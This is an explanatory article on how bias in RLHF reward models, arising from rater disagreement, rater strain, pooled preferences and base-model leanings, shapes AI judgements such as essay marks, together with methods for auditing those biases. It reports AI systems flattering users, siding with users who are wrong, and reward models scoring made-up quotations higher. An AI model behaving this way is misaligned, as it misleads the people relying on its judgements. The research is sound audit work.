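# How bias in learned reward models affects the stability of AI judgements

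## From human ratings to a model's judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score that predicts how much people would prefer it. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Schools, companies and private users ask the resulting models to mark essays, compare other models' work and give advice, and an error in the reward model can affect all of those judgements. A new release can also introduce such an error suddenly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model noticeably more flattering.

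### Fitting a reward to comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version of the pipeline that later work copied. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team split each ranking into pairs, six for four answers and 36 for nine, and fitted the reward model to the pairs. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the rankings were noisy. In the last step, reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is usually called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The reference policy is the same model before reinforcement learning.

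*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was more up to date but also longer and more cautious. A single recorded choice doesn't show which of these qualities mattered to the rater.

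To get from choices to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.5 and the Zuma answer 1.0. The gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is 0.82, so the model predicts that 82 raters in 100 would choose Ramaphosa. Fitting adjusts the reward model until such predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Each pair adds a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice. In this pair the rater chose Ramaphosa, so the loss is 0.20. If the rater had chosen Zuma, the loss would have been 1.70, and fitting would have pulled the two scores towards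 each other.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so scores of 12.5 and 11.0 would give the same 82%. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that if two reward functions differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, they imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. This considerably narrows the search for harmful errors. In this kind of training, a reward model does no damage by scoring every answer to a prompt ten points too high, but it does do damage by giving an extra half point to whichever answer agrees with the user.

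Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. It puts each answer on a single scale. If half the raters strongly prefer answer A and half strongly prefer answer B, the fitted gap is zero, as it would be if no rater had a preference. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert adds that this single number has to combine the effects of tone, format, length and honesty with those of the rater's culture and the interface the rater used.

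Developers still use reward models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, has an RLHF stage where a publicly available reward model scores the policy's answers. Other developers use generative reward models, which are language models that write their assessments as text. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), such a model compares every pair of answers the policy writes to a prompt. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several papers in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley-Terry ones, whereas according to Lambert's lecture they score lower than trained reward models on benchmarks. The two claims are probably about different kinds of model, since Lambert describes a general model with a judging prompt, while the Nemotron teams train theirs on preference data. Both *Rufus-Air* and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* also adjust the reward for answer length, which suggests that their developers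 do not fully trust the raw scores.

Developers don't need preferences when a program can check the answer, as a unit test checks code. They use preferences when no such check exists, as with most essay marks and most advice.

### Training against the reward

A policy trained only to raise its score would move towards answers unlike any the raters saw, where the reward model's numbers mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y$, training maximises

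$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers that the trained policy $\pi$ writes. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely gave. The policy that maximises the whole expression has a simple form:

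$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each answer's previous probability by $e$ raised to the power (reward divided by $\beta$).

If the reference policy gives each answer in the South African pair half the time, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained policy's odds for Ramaphosa are $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5 to 1. It gives that answer 82% of the time, which matches the split predicted among raters. With $\beta = 0.5$ the odds are 20 to 1, or 95%, and with $\beta = 5$ they are 1.35 to 1, or 57%. A small $\beta$ thus turns a majority preference among raters into an answer the policy gives almost every time, whether the reward gap reflects accuracy or a quirk of the raters.

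In every formula below, a large $\beta$ means weak optimisation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the penalty with $1/\beta$ instead, so a large $\beta$ in their theorems means strong optimisation. They also point out that the formula describes an ideal, which practical algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) approximate when training runs close to convergence and the model is flexible enough.

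The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point but does not make the reward more accurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports an experiment in which a "gold" reward model replaced human raters and a proxy reward model was trained on its labels. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance but produced no measurable gain in the gold score.

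Two other methods use the same comparisons. Best-of-N selection draws N answers from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one, without further training the policy. Increasing N strengthens the optimisation, much as decreasing $\beta$ does.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It does this by solving the formula above for the reward and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. Bias in the comparisons still reaches the policy, but there is no separate reward model to test before the policy is trained.

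### What counts as a judgement

A judgement here is a verdict, score, ranking or piece of evaluative advice that a model gives about a case it is given. When a teacher pastes in an essay and asks for a mark, the policy produces the mark as text, like any other answer, and reward training may have changed the probability of every mark on the scale.

Essay scoring is the easiest kind of AI judgement to check because human marks exist for comparison. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on its scale of 0 to 1000. The models also scored 1,400 essays in English. The study measures severity, meaning how low or high a judge scores on average relative to a reference. It does not trace any judge's severity to a reward model, and pretraining data or the wording of the rubric could have the same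 effect.

A second use is comparing model outputs. An LLM judge, a language model used to score or compare work, reads two answers and either picks the better one or reports a tie. Developers use these verdicts in benchmarks and in training, so one model's judgement can become the next model's reward. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how the company tried to improve its model Claude's advice about relationships by having Claude write two responses to each invented scenario and a separate copy of Claude grade them.

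In the same study, roughly 6% of a random sample of one million conversations were requests for personal guidance, on subjects from careers and money to parenting and ethics. A classifier found sycophancy, here meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. For example, the model sometimes agreed that the user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. The classifier was itself a Claude model, so any errors it makes affect these rates. Errors in advice are much harder to measure than a harsh mark, because advice has no score and usually no agreed right answer.

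### Bias, noise and the limits of repetition

A grader that marks essays out of 1000 might give marks that are 60 points too low on average. This is bias, an error in the same direction across cases that does not average out. The grader's marks for the same essay might also vary between runs, with a standard deviation of 40 points. This variation is noise, which averages towards zero over many runs. If the next release marks the same essays 90 points too low on average, the judgements have drifted by 30 points.

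A judgement is robust if it stays the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as a reworded instruction or a different order of answers. In formal analysis, stability is a property of the process that produced the grader. The process is stable if small changes in the data, the starting point or earlier versions lead to only small changes in the outcome. A perfectly stable process can still produce a grader with the same 60-point error every time, and that grader can be perfectly robust if it makes the error however the question is worded.

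Bias and noise combine in a simple way. If the runs are independent, averaging $n$ of them divides the variance of the noise by $n$ and leaves the bias alone, so the root-mean-square error, the typical size of the total error, is

$$\sqrt{60^2 + 40^2/n}$$

Suppose an essay deserves 620, the pass mark is 600, and the grader gives it 560 on average, with noise that follows a bell curve. The essay passes only when noise raises its mark by at least 40 points.

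| Runs averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Root-mean-square error | Chance that the 620-point essay passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 72 | 16% |
| 4 | 20 | 63 | 2% |
| 16 | 10 | 61 | below 0.01% |

Sixteen runs cost sixteen times as much as one and reduce the error by 11 points, but no number of runs gets it below 60. Repetition also makes the right result less likely for this student, who had a one-in-six chance of it with a single noisy run. Someone who checked only whether the grader's results were consistent would conclude that it had improved a lot.

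Real graders look similar in both bias and variance. One of Sunkavalli's judges, Amazon's Nova Pro, marked the ENEM essays 63 points below the human reference on average. Across the panel, the variance between runs was 1,877, a standard deviation of about 43 points. Sunkavalli writes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate", meaning that averaging repeated runs reduces the variance but leaves the bias.

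The toy grader leaves out disagreements between judge and reference over particular essays. A bias of 63 points and run-to-run noise of 43 would give a root-mean-square error of about 68 points when averaged over three runs, but Sunkavalli measured 167 for Nova Pro. These disagreements account for the rest. They include errors in the reference marks, which online correction platforms supplied without saying who gave them. They can largely cancel in the average for a whole year group, but they remain when the same judge rereads the same essay, so extra runs don't reduce them for the student who wrote it.

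Removing the 60-point error requires an outside standard, such as essays that people have marked, and keeping it out of the next release requires some knowledge of where it came from. An auditor with access to the reward model therefore tests it first, before anyone trains on it, while errors are still easy to fix, and uses the formula for the optimum to predict what training will do with any bias found. The auditor then measures the deployed judge too, because the prediction covers only one source of error. When the judgements change between releases, the auditor traces the change to a cause before correcting it, since correcting the wrong cause may hide the error without removing it. Proofs about the result come last, because a grader can be provably stable and still be 60 points too harsh.

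## Where bias and noise enter the feedback

Errors can enter a reward model through the people who compared the answers, the way developers combine those people's choices, or the language model that developers usually retrain to give the scores.

### Disagreement between raters

Ouyang's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and other teams have found similar rates. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% among human annotators on 300 prompts, compared with 60–75% in earlier work. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), a trained in-house group and an outside group gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference in quality and the other saw none.

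People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of answers a second time after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of the pairs. The rate was 74% for pairs where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

A simple model can estimate this noise. Suppose each person has a favourite in every pair and picks it with probability $q$ each time. Their choices in two sessions then match with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 0.68 when $q$ is 0.8. Two people with identical tastes would also agree only 68% of the time, so 73% agreement between strangers is no evidence that they want different things. The 0.8 is a rough estimate because the sample is small and the pairs came from one unusual task.

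Rating mistakes that are equally likely in both directions are noise, but they still shrink the reward gap between answers. If raters flipped 10% of their choices at random in the South African example, the Ramaphosa answer's share would fall from 82% to 75% and the fitted reward gap from 1.5 to 1.1. The better answer would still score higher, and collecting more labels would make that order easier to detect.

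Annotators often disagree without anyone having made a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of answers. Excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. The team read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Differences over length played a part in about 40% of them, and errors in an answer played a part in 14% in the first dataset and 24% in the second. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as taste or an ambiguous prompt.

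Reward models' scores mostly did not reflect disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between two answers' scores was about as large when annotators disagreed on which was better as when they agreed. Even on pairs that most annotators had called a tie, one large open reward model gave its higher-scoring answer a 76% chance of being preferred, compared with 84% on pairs with a clear favourite.

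Replacing people with language models makes the labels more consistent. In *TaP*, model annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. But models can still share a bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness. Their request did not mention agreement, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views. A small Llama model trained against a judge that used such rubrics wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics favoured the opposite values. The team had chosen these 20 values because they seemed likely to cause such agreement, and 20 randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions.

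### The preference for agreement

The best-known bias in human ratings is a preference for answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The team then fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

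$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters. The regression estimates all the weights together, so the weight on matching the user's beliefs measures how much that feature matters when two answers are equally truthful and equal on every other listed feature.

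Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of a rater's choice. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Belief-matching remained among the strongest predictors in reruns that left out parts of the data or one feature at a time, though an assertive tone sometimes outranked it.

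The control for truthfulness depends on the accuracy of GPT-4's labels. If GPT-4 failed to notice that a user was right, the regression would attribute an effect of truthfulness to agreement. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second test using 266 statements they knew to be misconceptions. They showed crowdworkers two replies to each, one that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user and explained why. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

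These crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions, so flattery cannot explain their choices. They probably could not tell which reply was right. A vote among five people removes individual mistakes, but it does not help when most voters are fooled in the same way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia have since derived the conditions under which such a bias among raters produces a gap in the reward.

### The rater's condition

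A rater's state might also affect their choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain, for instance after long exposure to prompts about abuse or self-harm, start to favour answers that give immediate and unconditional emotional support. They include a plan for testing this hypothesis, but nobody has yet measured the effect in preference data.

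The argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model but gives each rater a different reward function in each state. The dataset records the choice and not the state, so developers fit one reward function to a mixture of several. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing the supportive answer by $\delta$. If the probability without strain is $p_0$, the recorded share is

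$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47, and the fitted gap rises from zero to 0.12. If strain shifted different raters' judgements in different directions, the shifts would largely cancel and act as noise. No amount of averaging removes a shift in a common direction, even when the raters never influence one another.

Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each team, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 3-point shift stays the same, but the uncertainty around it becomes more than four times as large. A held-out test set labelled by the same workforce would not reveal the shift either.

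Most evidence of strain comes from content moderators and safety labellers, and little is public about the people who rank answers. The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that raters increasingly prefer unconditional validation as their exposure to distressing content accumulates. Testing this requires records held by developers and their contractors. Outsiders can check whether a model's extra warmth is concentrated on prompts about grief or loneliness, but a developer could have trained that pattern deliberately. The hypothesis would lose support if label patterns stayed flat over time after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions.

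### Pooling people who want different things

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. A rater's income, passing mood or reading of the instructions would count. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot with mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns in training to leave it out.

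Suppose 80% of the customers are well-off and lose 1 unit of usefulness from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant helps on average, since $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$. But 80% of the choices go against it, so the fitted gap is $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ in favour of leaving it out. More choices from the same customers only make this estimate more precise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average usefulness from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because raters' choices don't show how much they cared.

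Pooling feedback from different raters can also make the ranking of two answers depend on a third. Suppose two groups of raters compare three comments for a reward model on essay feedback: one frank, one encouraging and one vague. Group 1, with 60% of the raters, ranks the frank comment first, the encouraging one second and the vague one third. Group 2, with 40%, ranks the encouraging comment first, the vague one second and the frank one third.

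| Comment | Wins against frank | Wins against encouraging | Wins against vague | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Encouraging | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when raters compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit with a free score for each answer ranks the answers by their average win rate, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. The encouraging comment therefore ranks first. Its fitted score implies that 58% of raters would choose it over the frank comment, but 60% chose the frank one. Without the vague comment in the dataset, the frank comment would rank first.

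The raters' preferences stay the same throughout this example. A developer who collects new comparisons for each release, using answers from newer models, could reverse a reward model's ranking in the same way. Someone comparing two versions of a judge might then wrongly conclude that people's preferences had changed.

Pooling is harmless when the differences between raters act as noise, adding the same kind of independent random variation to every answer. The fitted order then matches the order of average usefulness. When the differences are tied to particular answers, as they are with the grant, they act as bias.

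In HH-RLHF, a real preference dataset, raters judged helpfulness in one half of the data and harmlessness in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A model trained on both halves scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness half and 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness half.

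The same team built a detector that needs no information about the raters. Their modified reward model gives each answer a spread of scores instead of one number, and $r^2$ measures how much of the total variation the answers explain. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two combined. An auditor can treat a low value as a warning that something outside the text affects the choices, though ordinary mistakes also lower it.

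Conflicting labels may also make a reward model use irrelevant cues. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models in early experiments to rely on features such as text format.

### What the base model contributes

A reward model is biased before it is trained on any comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and the others on Meta's Llama. It used 54 prompts, half asking for the greatest thing and half for the worst, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For each prompt, it ranked the scores the models gave to words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", or with communion, such as "love".

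The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The underlying language models had the same leanings in their word probabilities, before and after instruction training.

The ten reward models also differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the final gap, but the two came close together only with roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both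 with that much data. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve part of the base model.

This error is a bias because it is in the same direction across prompts. The comparison shows that the families differ, but not which is closer to what people want. It also used only one-word answers, so it doesn't show whether Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models would favour different essays.

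### Which errors more labels can fix

More comparisons reduced the inherited leaning because the raters did not share it, so their choices moved the two reward models towards the same scores. Nothing in the data corrects a bias that the raters do share. For the pair that should split 50–50 but splits 53–47 because of strain, the table gives the range in which the recorded share would fall 95% of the time if the labels were independent.

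| Labels for the pair | Recorded share for the supportive answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 43–63% |
| 1,000 | 50–56% |
| 10,000 | 52–54% |

With 100 labels, an analyst could not distinguish the shift from chance. With 10,000, the range is narrow enough to exclude the correct value of 50%. The extra labels make the estimate more consistent without correcting it, just as averaging more runs of the harsh essay grader did with its mark.

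### Bias or a real preference

Some of what researchers call bias may be something raters reasonably want, such as agreement with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated such cases by having a model grade whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They applied this to HH-RLHF, to votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

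| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma's team used, much of the preference for agreement appears where the user was right, which weakens the case for calling all of it bias. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was wrong, which does look like bias. Unlike Sharma's regression, these raw differences do not hold other qualities equal, so an agreeable answer may have won because it was clearer.

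A reward model can become a biased judge even when raters make no mistakes. If most users in a dataset are right, raters may justifiably prefer responses that agree with the user. The reward model may then learn to reward agreement in general, including when a user is wrong.

Asking raters the same question in different ways helps separate real preferences from errors. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that a genuine preference should survive a delay, a rewording and a change in the order of the answers. They found that inconsistent raters in two public datasets made systematic errors. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that change may reflect real differences of opinion, since removing raters also removes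 their views.

Consistency checks miss raters who consistently apply different standards. One rater may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and both would pass. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend studying how raters interpret the criteria and testing whether the same question works differently across groups.

A more direct way to test whether raters want agreement with the user or are mistaken about the facts would be to show them evidence that the user is wrong and ask them to choose again. Raters who switch had made a factual mistake, while those who still choose the agreeable answer probably do want agreement. A developer might respect that preference in a chatbot's tone, but letting it affect an essay mark would still be an error, because the mark is supposed to measure the essay.

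## Testing a reward model for bias before training on it

An auditor can test a finished reward model for bias without knowing where the bias came from. The auditor chooses a feature, such as flattery, and builds pairs of answers that differ only in that feature. For example, two answers might give an essay the same mark for the same reasons, but one opens by praising the writer's insight. The reward model scores both answers, and people say which they prefer. If the reward model favours the flattering answer in 80% of pairs and people favour it in 50%, training on that reward will probably make the policy more flattering than people want. Developers can also use such comparisons after release to trace a change in behaviour, as OpenAI did with a reward for personality.

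### Why a correlation is not enough

Comparing the scores of existing long and short answers takes less work than padding answers and rescoring them, but it is a less reliable test for length bias because longer answers often differ in other ways too. Suppose a reward model gives every correct answer 2 points and every wrong one 0, regardless of length. If 80% of the long answers in a dataset are correct and 50% of the short ones are, the long answers average 1.6 points and the short ones 1.0, even though padding an answer would never change its score.

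The auditor instead needs the average effect of changing the feature and nothing else:

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_0)\,]$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_0$ are the same answer to prompt $x$ with and without the feature. Auditors usually make such pairs by asking a language model to rewrite existing answers, but rewriting often changes other things too.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much beginning with a vowel affected the reward. The true effect should be about zero. GPT-4o was supposed to change only the opening, but it also corrected the typos. One review scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, which makes beginning with a vowel appear to lower the reward by 2 points.

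Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the answer twice and comparing the two rewrites. The second rewrite of this review restored the opening vowel but not the typos. Both rewrites scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. Across the dataset, adding more typos made the other estimates worse, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. When they applied the method to leading reward models, they estimated a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison had given.

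The method works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Typo correction meets the first condition. Changing the length may not, because a model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and delete them when it shortens one. The two rewrites would then still differ in content.

### Comparing reward models with people

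In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to test five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For the first three, they took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used 100 questions about language-processing research. GPT-4o answered each question and rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature, and the two rewrites formed a pair.

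Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged four of the features, and three members of the team judged vagueness because the questions needed expertise. The study tested four reward models trained on the same Skywork preference data. It also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as LLM judges.

On average, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, rising to over 50% for jargon and vagueness. The models favoured the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people.

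The conflict rate reflects both bias and noise. A reward model that chose at random would conflict with people in half of all pairs without favouring any feature. The difference between how often the model and people choose the answer with more of the feature measures bias better. In the sycophancy pairs, the reward models chose the agreeable answer slightly less often than people did, yet they conflicted with the majority in 40.6% of pairs. The LLM judges were biased towards the agreeable answer, choosing it in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

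The human verdicts were noisy too. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. On this measure, agreement averaged 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy. Three people voting at random would score 75%, or slightly less if they sometimes declared a tie. The majority verdict on a single pair is therefore weak evidence for these two features, although the overall rates are still informative.

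To measure how strongly choices depended on each feature, the study also correlated the choice in each pair with the difference in the amount of the feature between the two answers. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, so the reward model tended to choose the answer with more of the feature, while people leaned slightly the other way. These correlations are more informative than those from ordinary answers because the rewriting was meant to change only the feature.

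Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models exaggerate small patterns in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it. The reward models chose jargon less often, in 47.5% of the edited pairs, so exaggeration does not explain this result well. The people in the audit liked jargon much less than the annotators apparently had, perhaps because editing made it more noticeable.

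### Testing against known answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) mostly avoided the problem of noisy human votes by using questions with known answers. They tested four recent reward models, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older model based on DeBERTa. One of the Skywork models ranked first on RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark for reward models.

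To test for length bias, the researchers paired wrong answers to school maths problems with either concise or verbose correct answers. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct answers 171 and the verbose correct answers 477. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often whether it is concise or verbose. The DeBERTa model preferred it more often when it was verbose. Several newer models preferred it less often when it was verbose, probably because their developers had overcorrected for a preference for length.

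A plain correlation would not have shown this, because the leading Skywork model's rewards on RewardBench 2 still had a positive correlation of 0.27 with length. The result also differs from that of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who found a preference for longer answers but tested different reward models on general questions. A report of length bias should therefore state the direction of the bias and the type of question tested.

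The five models also rewarded confidence too much. When Fein and colleagues began correct answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored wrong answers higher when the answers contained no such doubt.

To test for sycophancy, the team kept only the questions on which each reward model had scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong suggestion in 24–63% of cases, and the leading Skywork model did so in 31%. A lack of knowledge does not explain these errors, because the models had chosen correctly without the suggestion.

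Two of the biases were new. The position of the correct answer in a list of options affected whether the reward model favoured it, with differences of 2–28% between positions. Rewards also varied with how closely an answer matched the style of particular language models, measured by how much more probable the answer was under one language model than under a panel of others. Correlations between this measure and reward averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.2–0.4 for some language models. The style test used existing answers rather than edited pairs, so some of the correlation may reflect real differences in quality.

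Fein and colleagues also tested which biases a simple correction could remove. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and calculates the score from it. The team subtracted the average hidden state of answers without a feature from the average for answers with it, and scaled the difference to length one. This gives a direction $p$ for the feature. The correction removes the part of each hidden state $h$ that lies along it:

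$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

This reduced the length and uncertainty biases in the models, and the order bias in three of the five. For sycophancy, reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems. The paper also classes style as resistant to this correction, because style is mixed up with content. These results cover only one kind of correction, so another method might remove a bias that this one could not.

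### Searching for unexpected biases

These audits tested features that researchers already suspected. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to look for unsuspected ones in the leading Skywork reward model. They wrote 20 topics, such as debugging Python code or asking for support for a conspiracy theory, and generated prompts on each. Six open models answered the prompts, and another language model looked at answers and their rewards and proposed features that might explain the differences in reward.

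The search tested each candidate feature on edited pairs. It kept features that raised the reward but that Claude Sonnet 4.5, used in place of human judges, rated lower. A language model then wrote variations of the remaining features, and the cycle repeated. After 320 candidates per topic, a validation round and a manual check, 17 features from seven topics remained. In a final test on new prompts, 10 of them had statistically significant effects for both the reward model and Claude.

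The strangest bias was a preference for three spaces between words. The search found it by varying "minor spelling or typographical errors", a feature that had lowered the reward. On questions about politics, triple spacing raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on which model did the rewriting, but Claude preferred the triple-spaced version in only 2% of pairs. Triple spacing raised the reward by 2.4 points for conspiracy theories and lowered it by 3.7 for workplace emails, so an average over all topics could have hidden the effect.

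The reward model also favoured invented evidence. In one example, a user asked whether a game update had secretly allowed players on different devices to play together. The edited answer added a made-up quotation from the developer. Such quotations raised the reward by 1.1 to 1.3 points on questions about invented events.

Seven of the 17 finalists failed the last test. In three cases, the effect was large when GPT-5 mini edited the answers and much smaller with the other two rewriters. One effect was 6.4 points with GPT-5 mini but 0.3 and 1.0 with the others. The search had used only GPT-5 mini until validation, and a search that keeps the largest effects will also tend to keep effects specific to its rewriter.

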